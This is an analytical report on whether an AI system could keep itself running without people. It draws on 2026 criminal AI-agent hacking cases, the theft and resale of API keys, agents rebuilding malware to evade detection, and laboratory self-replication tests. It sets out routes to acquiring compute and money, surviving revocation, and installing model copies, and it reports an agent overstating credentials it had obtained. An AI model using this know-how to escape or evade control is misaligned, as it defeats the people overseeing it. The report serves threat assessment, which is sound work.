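The institute's test was harder in one important way than real attacks, which may partly explain why a 30% success rate on an undefended network looks worse than what criminals achieved with weaker models. The model had to get through the network the institute gave it, with no person to help. The criminals could abandon a difficult target for an easier one, and someone could step in when an agent got stuck. A rogue AI could also choose easier targets, but it would have no person to help it, so neither kind of evidence matches its situation.

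### What people still supplied

The share of the work done by people varied less across these cases than you would expect from the headlines. People usually provided the first access or the means of getting it, and the agents did most of the work after that.

| Case | First way in | People's part | Agents' part |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-50014 | Mostly stolen or exposed credentials | Broad goals; extortion | Exploring systems, writing scripts, extracting data |
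| Six-hour harvest | The attacker's break-in to a cloud environment | First break-in; probably the written instructions | Scanning, harvesting, fixing errors |
| Ten-hour ransom attack | An exposed service | Overall direction; ransom negotiations | Mapping the network, taking credentials, replanning |
| Dekel and Fakterman's campaigns | Flaws in web applications | First access; objectives; strategic decisions | Reconnaissance, credential theft, lateral movement |
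| Swiss attacks | Not public | Unknown | Finding weaknesses and attacking, by the agency's general description |

An agent on its own would have to find its first way in, but this is probably not much of an obstacle. In November 2026 guidance quoted by The Hacker News, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre lists weaknesses that agents have been exploiting, including credentials that developers left in shared code and systems with default passwords or none. The search through 1.8 million apps was for much the same kind of mistake. People set up that search, but running it was routine work, and nothing in it seems beyond an agent that can already take over a cloud environment.

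### Whether speed and breadth are what is new

Nearly all the techniques in these cases are old. TrendAI's researchers write that "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors", but that attackers can now try thousands at once. Google's researchers likewise thought the six-hour harvest was notable for its speed and independence rather than for any new method.

Speed and breadth can't be the whole answer, because software has had both for a long time. More than twenty years ago, computer worms spread to tens of thousands of machines within minutes, far faster than any of these agents. But a worm does the same thing on every machine, and it stops spreading when it reaches systems without the flaw it was built to exploit.

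The newer ability is to move quickly through systems that differ from each other. One of Dekel and Fakterman's agents tried five ways of gaining higher privileges, one after another, and wrote its own code when ready-made programs failed. Another, inside the cloud account of an American hospitality and gaming company, got a credential by a different route after the first was blocked. It then looked through 20 cloud services in eight regions and went straight to the payment and financial data. Anthropic argues that unusual or obscure configurations used to give companies some protection, because attackers had to spend time working them out, but no longer do.

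eSecurity Planet suggests that the main change may be the shorter time between one successful step and the next, which fits this explanation. In an unfamiliar network, a human intruder spends much of that time working out what they have found. A script avoids the delay only by not working anything out. Agents do the working out, but fast enough that defenders have much less time to respond.

Adaptability also matters more for persistence than speed does. A system with no operator would keep encountering computers that nobody had prepared it for, with no expert to ask. The criminal cases are fairly strong evidence that agents can adapt in this way, at least over hours and days, but weaker evidence of how an agent would cope alone for months. Anthropic describes one hacktivist's month-long campaign that used a team of agents, but a person was still giving them their tasks.

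### How visible the agents were

The agents were often easy to recognise on the machines they broke into. In every campaign Dekel and Fakterman studied, the agents organised their commands under tidy headings and wrote unusually detailed comments. In more than half, their scripts contained notes explaining what the agent was doing and why. Some operators were careless too. One ShinyHunters affiliate exposed the address of their own staging server.

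Agents can be much harder to spot in network traffic. According to The Hacker News, Italy's national incident response team warned in November 2026 that each action looks normal on its own, and that defenders have to check the source, frequency and order of requests. The traffic from the six-hour harvest looked legitimate as it left because it came from the breached organisation's own addresses.

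Recognising an AI agent doesn't identify the person behind it. Investigators normally link attacks to a group by comparing reused files, but agents write new code as they go, so Unit 42 expects attribution to get harder. A rogue AI would have no person behind it, and defenders would need to know which machines and accounts it was using.

Stolen keys complicate this because an attacker can take a key from one company's systems and use it to enter another's. GTG-50014 took tokens belonging to about 40 organisations from a software provider. Those organisations had little chance of seeing the theft, since it happened on the provider's systems. The first sign in their own records would probably have been a login with a valid token.

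## Getting model access, computing power and money

Stolen credentials help an agent persist only if some of them let it run its model at someone else's expense. Most passwords and tokens give access to mailboxes or databases, which a criminal may be able to sell but which provide no computing power. An API key for a hosted model is more useful, because a thief can immediately run an agent on that model and the key's owner is billed. Anthropic adds that the thief can resell the key and that the thief's activity looks like the owner's.

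### Running on other people's keys

In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029 attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, along with software companies that serve them. The month-long campaign ran entirely on stolen AI keys. The hacktivist built a program that found keys people had exposed by mistake, checked that they worked and switched between them. Using a team of agents, this one person broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and took an estimated 12–26 GB of data, including records of party donors and members.

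GTG-50029 is the clearest criminal example of an operation that covered its AI costs by theft alone. The campaign lasted a month, but Anthropic doesn't report how many keys the operation used or how long each one worked. The case shows that a stock of stolen keys can last a month when a person has built a way to refill it.

In GTG-50014, a ShinyHunters affiliate stole a victim's AI keys from the victim's software suppliers, then used one of them for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations and keep building a shop for stolen payment cards. Three weeks seems long, given that the extra use appears on the owner's bill. Anthropic doesn't explain it, but perhaps the owner already spent so much on AI that the increase didn't stand out.

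If a key typically lasted three weeks, an agent that used one key at a time would need about 17 a year. Finding that many seems feasible, given how many keys developers leave exposed, but the timing is harder. An agent that runs on a hosted model needs a working key to look for another, because the model would have to do the searching. When a key fails, the agent's scaffolding can still try the next one on a list, but only if somebody or something filled the list beforehand. The keys may also all fail together, because a provider that learns to recognise the agent's activity can block it on every key for its models, including keys the agent hasn't used yet.

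### GTG-50020 and the model it never reached

GTG-50020 is a Russian-speaking criminal who used to break into hotel-booking and financial technology platforms, then began targeting the AI industry. The criminal got an AI vendor's automated testing system to reveal its credentials, including the vendor's keys for models from several providers. The attacks on that vendor and on unrelated targets then continued at the vendor's expense. Anthropic writes that the switch to the victim's keys happened "automatically", which could mean that software made the switch or only that the criminal routinely did so. The first reading would be more relevant to autonomous persistence, because the operation would have switched to a new source of model access without anyone deciding that it should.

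A later campaign from the same infrastructure attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. It repeated one approach that had worked, with small changes for each company. Anthropic does not say how many of the companies it got into.

The criminal tried more than a dozen ways to get access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and all of them failed. The criminal's keys came from Anthropic's customers, and a customer's key normally gives access only to the models that customer may use. A thief with a thousand such keys would have a lot of computing power but would still lack access to a model that has no customers.

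Being limited to released models is a small obstacle for an agent whose only goal is to keep running, because released models were good enough for every operation in Anthropic's report. The limit would matter much more for an unreleased model trying to keep itself running, because few access keys to that model would exist outside the company.

### Buying stolen access

Criminals who don't want to steal keys themselves can buy stolen access. Security companies call the theft of paid AI access "LLMjacking". Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets for the credentials and victims with hundreds of thousands of dollars in fraudulent cloud bills. David's *LLMjacking* (2026), a summary of Google's findings, reports that some victims' bills grew by more than $100,000 in a single day and that some reached $1 million before the access ended. TechRadar's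 *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reports that the $100,000 accumulated "in minutes", which looks like an exaggeration of the daily figure.

Stolen access sells for far less than it can cost the victim. One service sells an unlimited plan for about $60 a month, and Google believes that it runs on stolen keys. The service would need 1,667 customers to take in $100,000 a month, an amount a victim can lose in a day. The reseller can charge so little because the victims pay for the model. Heavy use also makes the theft obvious. *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов. Хакеры продавали безлимитный ИИ по $60* (Antipov, 2026) describes half a million requests in eight hours, or about 17 a second, and a victim left with a bill of nearly $1 million.

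Other criminal products also run on stolen API keys. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Bitsight found stolen keys powering an autonomous hacking tool that sellers offer on criminal forums.

This market lowers the amount that a rogue AI would have to earn, because it could pay a reseller $60 a month for stolen access instead of covering the cost of running a frontier model. But resellers can be unreliable. GTG-50021, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, advertised cheap access to Claude, but Anthropic found that it secretly passed customers' requests to a different model. The group also stole customers' own Anthropic credentials and sold them to other resellers.

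A human customer of GTG-50021 would have got worse answers and lost some credentials. An agent could lose more, because the model makes its decisions. If a reseller replaced Claude with a weaker model, the scaffolding might continue with the same task list and files while a different model chose the next step. The operation would then persist, but arguably not the AI that started it.

Some thieves have found ways to make stolen access last. In one scheme, criminals set up websites that posed as discount AI services and persuaded visitors to install malicious software. When victims discovered the theft and reset their accounts, the software collected the new credentials. This provides a steadier supply than a single stolen key, for as long as the software stays on the victim's machine.

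### The attack on Perplexity

On December 2, 2026, the AI search company Perplexity disclosed that an AI agent had spent about two weeks trying to break into its systems. According to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026), the agent was looking for cloud credentials that would let it use two frontier models through Amazon Bedrock, a service that offers models from several companies. Perplexity did not name the models.

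The activity lasted from October 24 to November 8. It began with a few new accounts and a small number of requests. On November 2 the agent sped up and sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes, an average of about 62 a second, and Perplexity's agent platform flagged the new accounts. The Hacker News reports a peak of more than 200 requests a second, which Le Monde Informatique's *Un agent autonome a tenté de pirater Perplexity pour dérober des identifiants* (2026) gives as the rate for the whole burst.

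Perplexity says that its defences blocked every attempt. In one 14-hour stretch, the agent made 3,681 guesses at where the company might keep secret files but opened none, according to Markovic (2026), in *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies*. The activity stopped within a week of the first large burst.

A person set the goal. The attacker used an open-source framework. Markovic explains that its operator enters a goal, and the software then records what the agents learn and gives them further tasks. ThreatRoundup's *One Prompt, 276 Tasks* (2026) also describes one person typing in a goal and the system then trying for weeks. Somebody also had to provide a server and a model for the agents to run on. The agents therefore already had model access and were looking for more or better access, which the operator presumably intended to use or sell.

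Perplexity knows these details because the attacker left more than 10,000 files on a server open to the internet. The files showed campaigns with the same final goal against two other companies. At the first, the agent apparently used a customer's old but still working credential to take administrator control of that customer's workspace, then obtained cloud credentials. At the second, it apparently broke into a demonstration system, left itself a way back in, and took stored passwords and cloud keys.

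Perplexity warned both companies on November 4 but could not independently confirm how far the agent had got, according to *Взломщик, который не устаёт и не сдаётся. Perplexity столкнулась с автономной кибератакой* (Antipov, 2026). Perplexity's evidence is the agent's own records, which ThreatRoundup notes may overstate what happened. This concern is serious because, in the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude claimed to have credentials that didn't work. The agent probably got in somewhere, but the headlines about two compromised companies sound more certain than the evidence allows.

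Even if the records are accurate, the agent never got the access to models that its operator wanted, according to ThreatRoundup. A cloud credential works only for the services its owner has authorized, and many credentials give no access to AI services. So an agent can be good at stealing cloud credentials and still fail to find one that can be used to run a frontier model.

The agent was persistent in the everyday sense that it kept trying. In one of the campaigns, a single worker agent created 276 further tasks in 19.5 hours, or about one every four minutes, and ran up to 14 at once. Perplexity also counted 37 times when the agent marked a line of attack as a dead end. Later tasks used 19 of these dead ends as starting points for new work.

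The agent therefore seems to have met METR's criterion of recognising a failing strategy and adopting another, though it is harder to tell how well it did this. It returned to half of its dead ends, which could show resourcefulness or a failure to give up, depending on how many of the 19 led to progress.

Of the criminal cases, this one comes closest to an AI system acquiring its own model access. But the agent's survival never depended on the result, because the operator kept it supplied throughout, even while it failed for two weeks. An agent relying on a key with three weeks left would have used most of that time on failed attempts at Perplexity.

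### Open-weight models and the hardware they need

An AI company can do little about a model that runs on somebody else's hardware, as a case from the same Anthropic report shows. A contractor used Claude to help build a mass surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, which interrupted the design work but didn't affect the finished platform, because it used local models on the service's own premises. The case involved government premises and no hacking, but a criminal with enough hardware would have the same protection.

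The difficulty is getting the hardware. A model with 122 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, needs about 244 GB of memory just to hold its weights. Many data-centre GPUs have 80 GB each, so the model would need four. Compressing the weights to one byte per parameter halves the memory to 122 GB, which fits on two GPUs, but usually reduces quality. Barnett puts the top open models at around one terabyte, so they would need at least 13 of these GPUs.

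The agents that moved through corporate networks in 2026 mostly found web servers, databases and office computers, few of which have even one suitable GPU. Some large servers have 244 GB of ordinary memory and can run a model, but usually far too slowly to carry out an attack at the speeds investigators recorded. An agent that breaks into 40 companies may therefore be able to leave a backdoor in each one but still have nowhere to run its model.

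A rogue AI could instead rent GPUs. At an illustrative price of $2 per GPU per hour, four would cost $192 a day, or $5,760 for 30 days. Criminals have already automated parts of the renting process. GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group, had AI workflows that registered internet domains and set up the servers for its phishing emails. But the spies supplied the money and accounts, and hosting for emails is much cheaper than GPUs.

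A third route is to use stolen cloud accounts. Whoever controls a company's cloud account may be able to rent GPUs in its name and run an open-weight model on them. This avoids relying on an AI provider, but still requires a cloud provider. Cloud companies often limit how many GPUs an account can rent, and the account's owner can still see the charges. An agent may also already be running on suitable hardware, as Alibaba's ROME agent was when it used GPUs to mine cryptocurrency during its own training.

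An agent using a stolen key needs no hardware to run the model, but it loses access if either the organisation that owns the key or the provider notices and acts. An open-weight model needs scarce equipment, but once somebody has paid for it, only the people who control the machines can switch the model off. An agent could start with stolen keys and use them to earn or steal enough money for hardware. No agent in the criminal operations in Anthropic's report did this on its own initiative, and the criminals had little reason to want it.

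### What the criminals earned

Large figures appear often in reports of AI-assisted crime, but most of them are demands or losses, not income.

| Source of money | Amount | Evidence of payment |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-50020's stolen data | $1.5–2.5 million sought | No payment reported |
| Bug bounties, GTG-50014 affiliate | $2,000 and $5,000 | The attacker's own claim |
| Stolen payment cards, GTG-50014 affiliate | No figure published | The shop existed; no sales figures |
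| Resold AI access | About $60 per customer per month | The service was on sale; no customer count |

GTG-50020 stole roughly 26 GB of data from one victim and tried to get $1.5 million for it, either by extortion or by selling it to others. Anthropic doesn't report any payment. This isn't strong evidence that nobody paid, because victims often keep ransoms secret, but it means the case can't show that an AI-assisted theft made any money.

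The only specific income in these cases is $7,000 that one attacker claimed to have collected in two bug bounties, which companies pay to researchers who report security flaws. The attacker had also broken into and extorted the companies said to have paid. If the claim is true, the money came through a legitimate channel that pays people for much the same skill as breaking in. An agent could probably find and write up such flaws, but it would also need an account in the name of somebody the bounty programme was willing to pay.

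Identity checks may be a weaker barrier to AI systems than they look. GTG-50020 had an automated system that opened accounts on exchanges and marketplaces, got them through identity verification and stored them for later use. In a separate scheme, the criminal tricked real people into completing genuine identity checks and then took over the verified sessions. The *International AI Safety Report* expressed doubt that AI models could reliably pass such checks, and this case seems to go beyond what it expected.

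These two findings are compatible. The safety report assessed what a model could do, whereas GTG-50020 had a system that a person had built. That system used commercial services and, in the second scheme, faces and documents that victims unknowingly supplied. An agent without an operator would have to build something similar or buy verified accounts from someone who had. Anthropic doesn't report how many accounts the system produced, how long they lasted or whether they earned anything.

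People still made the decisions about money, and Anthropic writes that they remained heavily involved in turning what the agents found into income. This may be as much because criminals don't trust agents with these tasks as because agents can't do them. A criminal can tolerate many mistakes from an agent scanning for weaknesses, but would be foolish to risk even one while it negotiates a seven-figure ransom or moves the proceeds.

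Cashing out might be less of a problem for a rogue AI than for a criminal. Criminals want money that a bank will accept, and investigators often catch them when they convert cryptocurrency into it. An AI has no living expenses, so if a hosting company or a reseller of stolen keys accepted cryptocurrency, it could spend its income without using a bank. It would then depend on those suppliers, some of whom would cheat it.

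### Tests of agents that run businesses

Experiments in which AI agents do legal work provide better financial records than criminal cases do, because the experimenters can see all of the money. In *Project Vend*, a 2025 experiment, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money. Claude sold some goods below cost, gave discounts to customers who talked it into them, and for a while told people to pay into an account that didn't exist.

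That last mistake would be disastrous for a system trying to support itself. The shop largely stopped losing money later in 2025, when it used newer Claude models, better tools and stricter procedures.

Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025) tested the same ability in a simulation in which agents ran a vending machine business for many simulated days. The best model ended with more money on average than the one person who tried the task. But the average hides runs that collapsed, which every model had and often failed to recover from. Some collapsed after the model wrongly treated a delivery as having arrived, for example. A business can survive a bad month with a loan, but an agent that runs out of money after a mistake also loses access to its model.

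Freelance work was even harder for agents. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested them on 240 projects, such as design and data work, that human freelancers had completed for pay. The best agent produced acceptable results on 2.5% of them. Models have improved so much since then that all three results are best read as a record of 2025. As of late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and some of that work is worth more than a day of GPU rental.

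In each test, the organisers supplied the model and arranged the customers, goods or projects. An independent agent would have to find paying customers and cover its own running costs. But it wouldn't be limited to honest work, and if it stole its inputs, the victims would pay for them.

### One payment or a regular income

Running a 122-billion-parameter model on four GPUs costs $192 a day, so the $7,000 in claimed bug bounties would cover about 36 days. To break even, the agent would have to earn $5,760 every 30 days, and more if it had to buy accounts, replace lost servers or pay suppliers who cheated it. Nobody has published a criminal case in which an agent covered its costs without a person handling some of the money.

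One large ransom could make regular income unnecessary. The lowest ransom GTG-50020 sought, $1.5 million, would pay for the same four GPUs for about 21 years, which is longer than the model would be worth running. The agent would still have to hold on to the money and keep finding somebody willing to rent it machines.

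## Keeping access after discovery

A victim who notices stolen credentials in use can revoke them, and a security company that finds a piece of malware can update its products to block it. An AI system that persisted on its own would have to withstand countermeasures like these.

In the criminal cases, "persistence" can mean three things: a foothold in a victim's system survives the victim's attempts to remove it, a campaign resumes after an interruption because somebody stored its records and instructions, or an agent itself keeps running. Investigators have documented surviving footholds and resumable campaigns well, but there is much less evidence about whether an agent can keep itself running, which a rogue AI would need to do.

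### Malware that agents rebuilt

GTG-20006, the Russian espionage group, targeted more than 20 organisations, most of them government, defence and diplomatic bodies in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) links the group to Midnight Blizzard, which Western intelligence agencies consider part of Russia's foreign intelligence service.

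The group used implants, programs installed on a victim's computer that give the spies access. Security products catch many implants by recognising a known file. Spies then have to produce a version that the products don't recognise, which used to take a programmer's time. GTG-20006 gave much of this work to AI agents. According to Anthropic, the agents monitored whether security products had started to detect the group's malware, and if so, modified and rebuilt it until it was no longer detected. The new version was then ready for use against victims. The human operator stepped in mainly to adjust the written instructions for these workflows.

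Anthropic is not entirely consistent about how independently the agents worked. It writes in one passage that the agents rebuilt the malware "autonomously", and in another that the spies used Claude to find and change the parts that security products had flagged. Its overview places the group's hands-on attacks in the middle of the range of autonomy because a person made each targeting decision. These descriptions could all be true if agents rebuilt the malware unattended and people chose the victims.

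Rebuilding malware is also convenient to automate because a security product either flags the file or doesn't, and if a version fails, the agent can try again. An agent trying to keep itself running might not be able to retry, because if it loses its only server, it has no machine left on which to look for a new one.

Secondary coverage has reported that the rebuilding went on for 130 days, but neither the text of Anthropic's report nor CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* gives a duration. The best dates come from Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch*, a separate investigation of part of the same operation, to which Anthropic and OpenAI contributed. Microsoft found that the group had been using AI in its operations since February 2026 and attacking travellers through hotel Wi-Fi since early May. The intrusions were still going on when Microsoft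 published its findings on July 31.

The group therefore used AI for at least five months, so 130 days of rebuilding is possible. But the rebuilding may have started partway through the operation or happened only a few times. Microsoft saw the group change its main implant rapidly but doesn't report how many versions there were or how many were produced by agents.

That implant also had a defence that used ordinary code and no AI. It set up several ways to start again when the computer restarted, and a constantly running routine restored any that defenders removed. This would have kept working even if the spies had lost access to Claude.

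### Footholds that need no agent

Other groups left footholds that could outlast the agents that helped create them. GTG-50029, the hacktivist who used stolen AI keys, corrupted one victim's backups so that restoring the system from them would infect it again. Anthropic writes that this was "presumably" to keep access, and doesn't report whether the victim ever used the backups. A foothold like this can lie dormant for as long as the victim keeps the backups, without any server or model running.

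Anthropic has evidence, which it doesn't describe, that the group behind the GTG-1002 campaign gave other teams of people its access to the hacked networks once the first intrusions had produced the intelligence it wanted. Claude's notes on each attack made it easier for one operator to take over from another. It isn't clear whether the teams that received the access used AI.

GTG-20006 had scheduled jobs that renewed stolen access tokens and copied files from victims' cloud storage with no human involvement. These jobs could have been simple scripts rather than an AI agent maintaining its own access. A phone app renews its login in much the same way and can stay logged in for months. Anthropic does not say that a model made any decisions in these jobs, though AI may have helped to write them.

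A dormant foothold is valuable to a spy because the spy can come back later and use it. A rogue AI could use one only if it was still running somewhere else, or if the foothold contained enough to start it again. None of the footholds in these accounts is known to have contained a model or a way to start one.

### Who bears the cost of detection

According to Anthropic, a new detection used to slow attackers down because somebody had to rewrite the malware. With AI, capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", get round detections faster than defenders can develop and deploy them.

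The case supports the argument only with that qualification. Anthropic doesn't report how long a rebuild took, how many attempts it needed, or how long the new version went undetected, so nobody can tell whether the agents were faster than the defenders. Martin notes that the company also doesn't publish overall figures on the misuse it detects, so nobody can tell how common such rebuilding is.

Replacing detected malware faster could let attackers have working malware much more of the time. Suppose, for illustration, that malware works for 10 days before security products detect it, and that a programmer then needs 10 days to replace it. The attackers have working malware half the time. If agents can replace it in half a day, that rises to about 95% of the time. If defenders then detected each version after one day instead of 10, the attackers would still have working malware about 67% of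 the time. To get back to half, defenders would have to detect each version within half a day, 20 times as fast as before.

The example assumes that changing the file is enough to escape detection. This is roughly true of defences that recognise known files, but others watch what a program does, such as setting itself to start with the computer or reading the passwords stored in a browser. These defences can still detect a rebuilt file that does the same things. Most of the detections Microsoft lists for this campaign are based on behaviour. To avoid them, the attackers would have to change how the malware works and might lose a function they wanted.

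Agents could presumably help with that too. Microsoft found that the group's credential stealer already included a measure against one behavioural detection, with code comments explaining the author's reasoning. Microsoft thinks AI may have helped write it. Watching behaviour also makes more work for defenders, because legitimate programs do many of the same things. Microsoft warns that one of its recommended searches may turn up harmless files, so somebody has to check the results.

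Revoking access is a different sort of defence because rebuilding can't restore a cancelled token. Microsoft recommends automatic rules that cut off a user whose account appears to be at high risk and make them log in again. This won't help much if an implant is still on the user's computer, because it can steal the new login, so the victim has to clean the machine as well.

Attackers have also prepared for victims revoking their access. GTG-20006 used AI to automate the registration of its own devices in victims' cloud environments, and the ShinyHunters affiliates created new credentials inside victims' accounts so that they would keep access if the stolen ones were changed. A victim who resets only the credentials known to be stolen would miss these additions. Finding and removing them all may take a lot of work, but the attackers then have to break in again. Anthropic's claim about costs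 is therefore most convincing for defences that recognise files and least convincing for thorough revocation.

### Campaigns that resume from stored files

A language model has no record of earlier sessions unless software stores one and feeds it back in. Any campaign that lasts longer than one session therefore depends on stored records. In the GTG-1002 campaign, these records preserved Claude's context for several days.

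Anthropic describes GTG-10007 as a group of Chinese-speaking operators, probably based in Changsha, including at least two undergraduates. The group targeted roughly fifty organisations, and its thefts included student data from an education technology company. It saved its target lists, stolen credentials, standing instructions and the state of each operation so that a new session could start where the last one had stopped.

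Some of the work continued while the operators were away. Thirteen agents ran on a schedule and collected material from websites and social media, including public pages of the American military and government. Other software summarised the material, scored it and delivered digests to a portal. The group also had Claude search around the clock for unknown flaws in security products and network equipment. One workflow identified more than a dozen possible flaws in a month.

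Anthropic doesn't report how long the operators left the agents unattended, and round-the-clock work may only mean that the agents kept running while the operators slept. The scheduled agents were also collecting publicly available material, so few people had a reason to track them down and stop them. When the automated work led to an intrusion, the operators became more involved.

The group's reconnaissance workflow is more relevant to rogue AI. People set its initial scope, but it stored the findings from each round in memory and used them to add targets for the next. A task list that grows this way could keep an agent running without an operator, even if the agent had nothing like a wish to survive.

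Anthropic found a similar reliance on stored instructions in political influence operations, whose operators reused files of political doctrine almost word for word over hundreds of sessions. Because the files kept the output consistent, the people producing the content did not have to coordinate with or even know one another. Instructions can therefore keep shaping a campaign after the person who wrote them leaves.

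### Whether any agent kept itself running

GTG-10007's collection agents may well have stopped at the end of each scheduled run. If a timer reliably starts the next run and the agent gets its old records back, the campaign continues much as if the agent had never stopped.

The timer, the records and the model access all have to remain available, though, and in these cases people had set them up. None of the accounts describes an agent losing one of them and replacing it without help. GTG-50029's program for switching between stolen keys came closest, but it protected only the model access, and a person had built it.

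Malware that uses AI to rewrite itself isn't necessarily a self-sustaining AI, because it may depend on a model hosted elsewhere. In 2025, Google described PROMPTFLUX, malware that asked Google's Gemini model to rewrite its code. The program saved the new version where it would run when the computer started, and tried to copy itself to other drives. These copies didn't include Gemini, which stayed on Google's servers, so a copy that couldn't reach it couldn't have rewritten itself again. Google classed PROMPTFLUX as experimental, but it also listed other malware that it had seen in real operations.

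By 2026, attackers were running models on their victims' computers. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports two such cases from Google's research. UNC6508, a group Google links to China, attacked American medical facilities and used compromised cloud environments to host a local model. In April, Google's incident response unit, Mandiant, found a different attacker using hijacked cloud environments to get powerful GPUs and run AI at the victim's expense.

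These two cases provide missing evidence about computing power by showing that a break-in can provide somewhere to run a model. But the owner of the cloud environment can still shut the model down, and ITPro doesn't report how long either attacker kept the models running. It is also unclear whether agents or people set the models up.

The system that Google found turning security updates into attacks had much of what an agent would need to keep running, but Otto's account doesn't include how long it ran. The attempt to break into Perplexity is known to have lasted two weeks, but the agent's operator supplied the server and the model, and the agent may have been idle for some of that time. In Anthropic's most autonomous cases, agents worked with little supervision for "hours or days at a time".

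| Operation | Kind of persistence | Documented duration | Who or what maintained it | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, rebuilt malware | Foothold | None for the rebuilding; at least five months for the AI-assisted operation | Agents, with people adjusting the workflows | Access to a model; servers to deliver new versions |
| GTG-20006, renewed tokens | Foothold | Not reported | Scheduled jobs | Victims not revoking the access |
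| GTG-50029, corrupted backups | Foothold | Not reported; the whole campaign lasted a month | Nobody, once in place | The victim restoring from the backups |
| GTG-1002, access passed on | Foothold | Not reported | Other teams of people | The access staying undiscovered |
| GTG-1002, stored records | Resumable campaign | Several days | The group's software and Claude's notes | Operators' accounts and servers |
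| GTG-10007, campaign memory | Resumable campaign | At least a month for one research workflow | Agents and operators | Stored files; access to Claude |
| GTG-10007, thirteen collection agents | Scheduled agents | Not reported | A timer | Machines and model access that people had arranged |
| UNC6508, local model | Model on victims' computers | Not reported | Not reported | The cloud environments' owners not noticing |
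| Attempt on Perplexity | Running agent | October 24 to November 8, 2026 | Software, from one human goal | The operator's server and model |

None of these durations measures how long an agent survived after somebody began trying to stop it. The closest figure is from the GTG-1002 case, in which Anthropic spent ten days investigating and banned accounts as it found them. Parts of the campaign may have continued on accounts it had not yet found, but Anthropic doesn't say whether they did. It does say that the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained. An agent that has to keep working to survive would run the same risk of detection.

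## Laboratory tests of autonomous replication

No public account describes a criminal's agent installing a working copy of itself, including its model, on another machine. Researchers have had agents do this in laboratories, where they can count every failure and control how much help the agent gets. The success rates depend so heavily on that help that they mean little on their own.

### Early tests of separate skills

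In METR's 2023 tests, agents built on GPT-4 and Claude attempted 12 tasks related to surviving and spreading, and completed only the easiest. Pan and colleagues, at Fudan University in Shanghai, tested whether agents could copy themselves. They gave each agent a machine that already held its model's files and told it to start a second running copy, so it didn't have to break into anything. In March 2025 they reported that 11 of 32 systems had succeeded, some of them using models with only 14 billion parameters. One Qwen model with 32 billion parameters succeeded 70% of the time, according to Air and colleagues. Small models could therefore already install a copy of themselves if somebody else supplied the machine.

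UK AISI, the government institute that built the simulated corporate network described earlier, published a broader benchmark called RepliBench in April 2025. It has 20 groups of tasks covering four abilities: obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out, installing them on new computers, and staying there. Where possible, the institute simulated outside services such as payment processors and cloud providers. The agents did each task separately and never had to replicate from start to finish.

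The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups. The score counted a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded, so it can make a model seem closer to the full ability than it is. A model with a 7% chance of success on each attempt would solve a task at least once in ten tries 52% of the time.

Newer models soon did better. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) covers 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models from summer 2025 succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were best at obtaining computing power and money, and struggled to install copies and keep lasting access to the machines. The institute still thought models were unlikely to replicate in real conditions. Another benchmark, *SOCK* (2025), scores replication and persistence separately on five tasks. It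 also found significant obstacles to making copies that last.

UK AISI designed RepliBench mainly to identify models that probably can't replicate on their own because they can't do the component tasks. The institute does not claim that a model that passes every task could replicate.

### Why scores on single steps mislead

If replication takes six independent steps and an agent succeeds at each one 90% of the time, it completes all six 53% of the time (0.9 to the power of six). At 70% per step, it does so 12% of the time.

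If an agent can try each step twice, its chance of success at each step rises from 70% to 91%, and its chance of completing all six rises from 12% to 57%. But an agent that triggers an alarm or deletes files it needs may not get a second attempt.

Steps can also fail for a shared reason. If a model misunderstands the whole task in 30% of runs and otherwise does everything correctly, each step succeeds 70% of the time, and so does the full sequence. The model's single-attempt result is then much better than multiplying the steps' success rates would suggest. Retries may not help much, though, because the model could misunderstand the task in the same way each time.

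### Copies that make copies

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the full sequence in May 2026. In each run, an agent started on one simulated machine and had to copy a model to another, which had GPUs that could run it. The target machine hosted a web application that stored credentials for logging in to the machine, and the researchers had built the application with a single, easily exploited weakness. They gave the agent the target's address and told it to break in, take the credentials and install a working model with its scaffolding. The agent had to find the weakness and work out the installation itself. A run succeeded if the new model answered a request.

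| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success without refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

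Excluding refusals is reasonable in a test of ability. The Qwen models refused inconsistently, and the researchers could avoid refusals by describing the task differently. A criminal could do the same, and an AI system copying itself on its own initiative would presumably not refuse.

Claude's improvement came almost entirely after the break-in. Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 runs, but transferred the weights in only eight and produced a working copy in two. Its average success rate over the eight steps the researchers tracked was 78%, counting at each step only the runs that had reached it, compared with 97% for Opus 4.6. The share of runs that ended in a working copy rose much more, from 6% to 81%, so a benchmark that reported only average step scores would have understated the improvement.

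The 81% is the rate at which Claude installed Qwen rather than itself, because Claude's own weights stayed with Anthropic. The new copy of Qwen would have to make the next break-in, so Claude's success rate applies only to the first generation.

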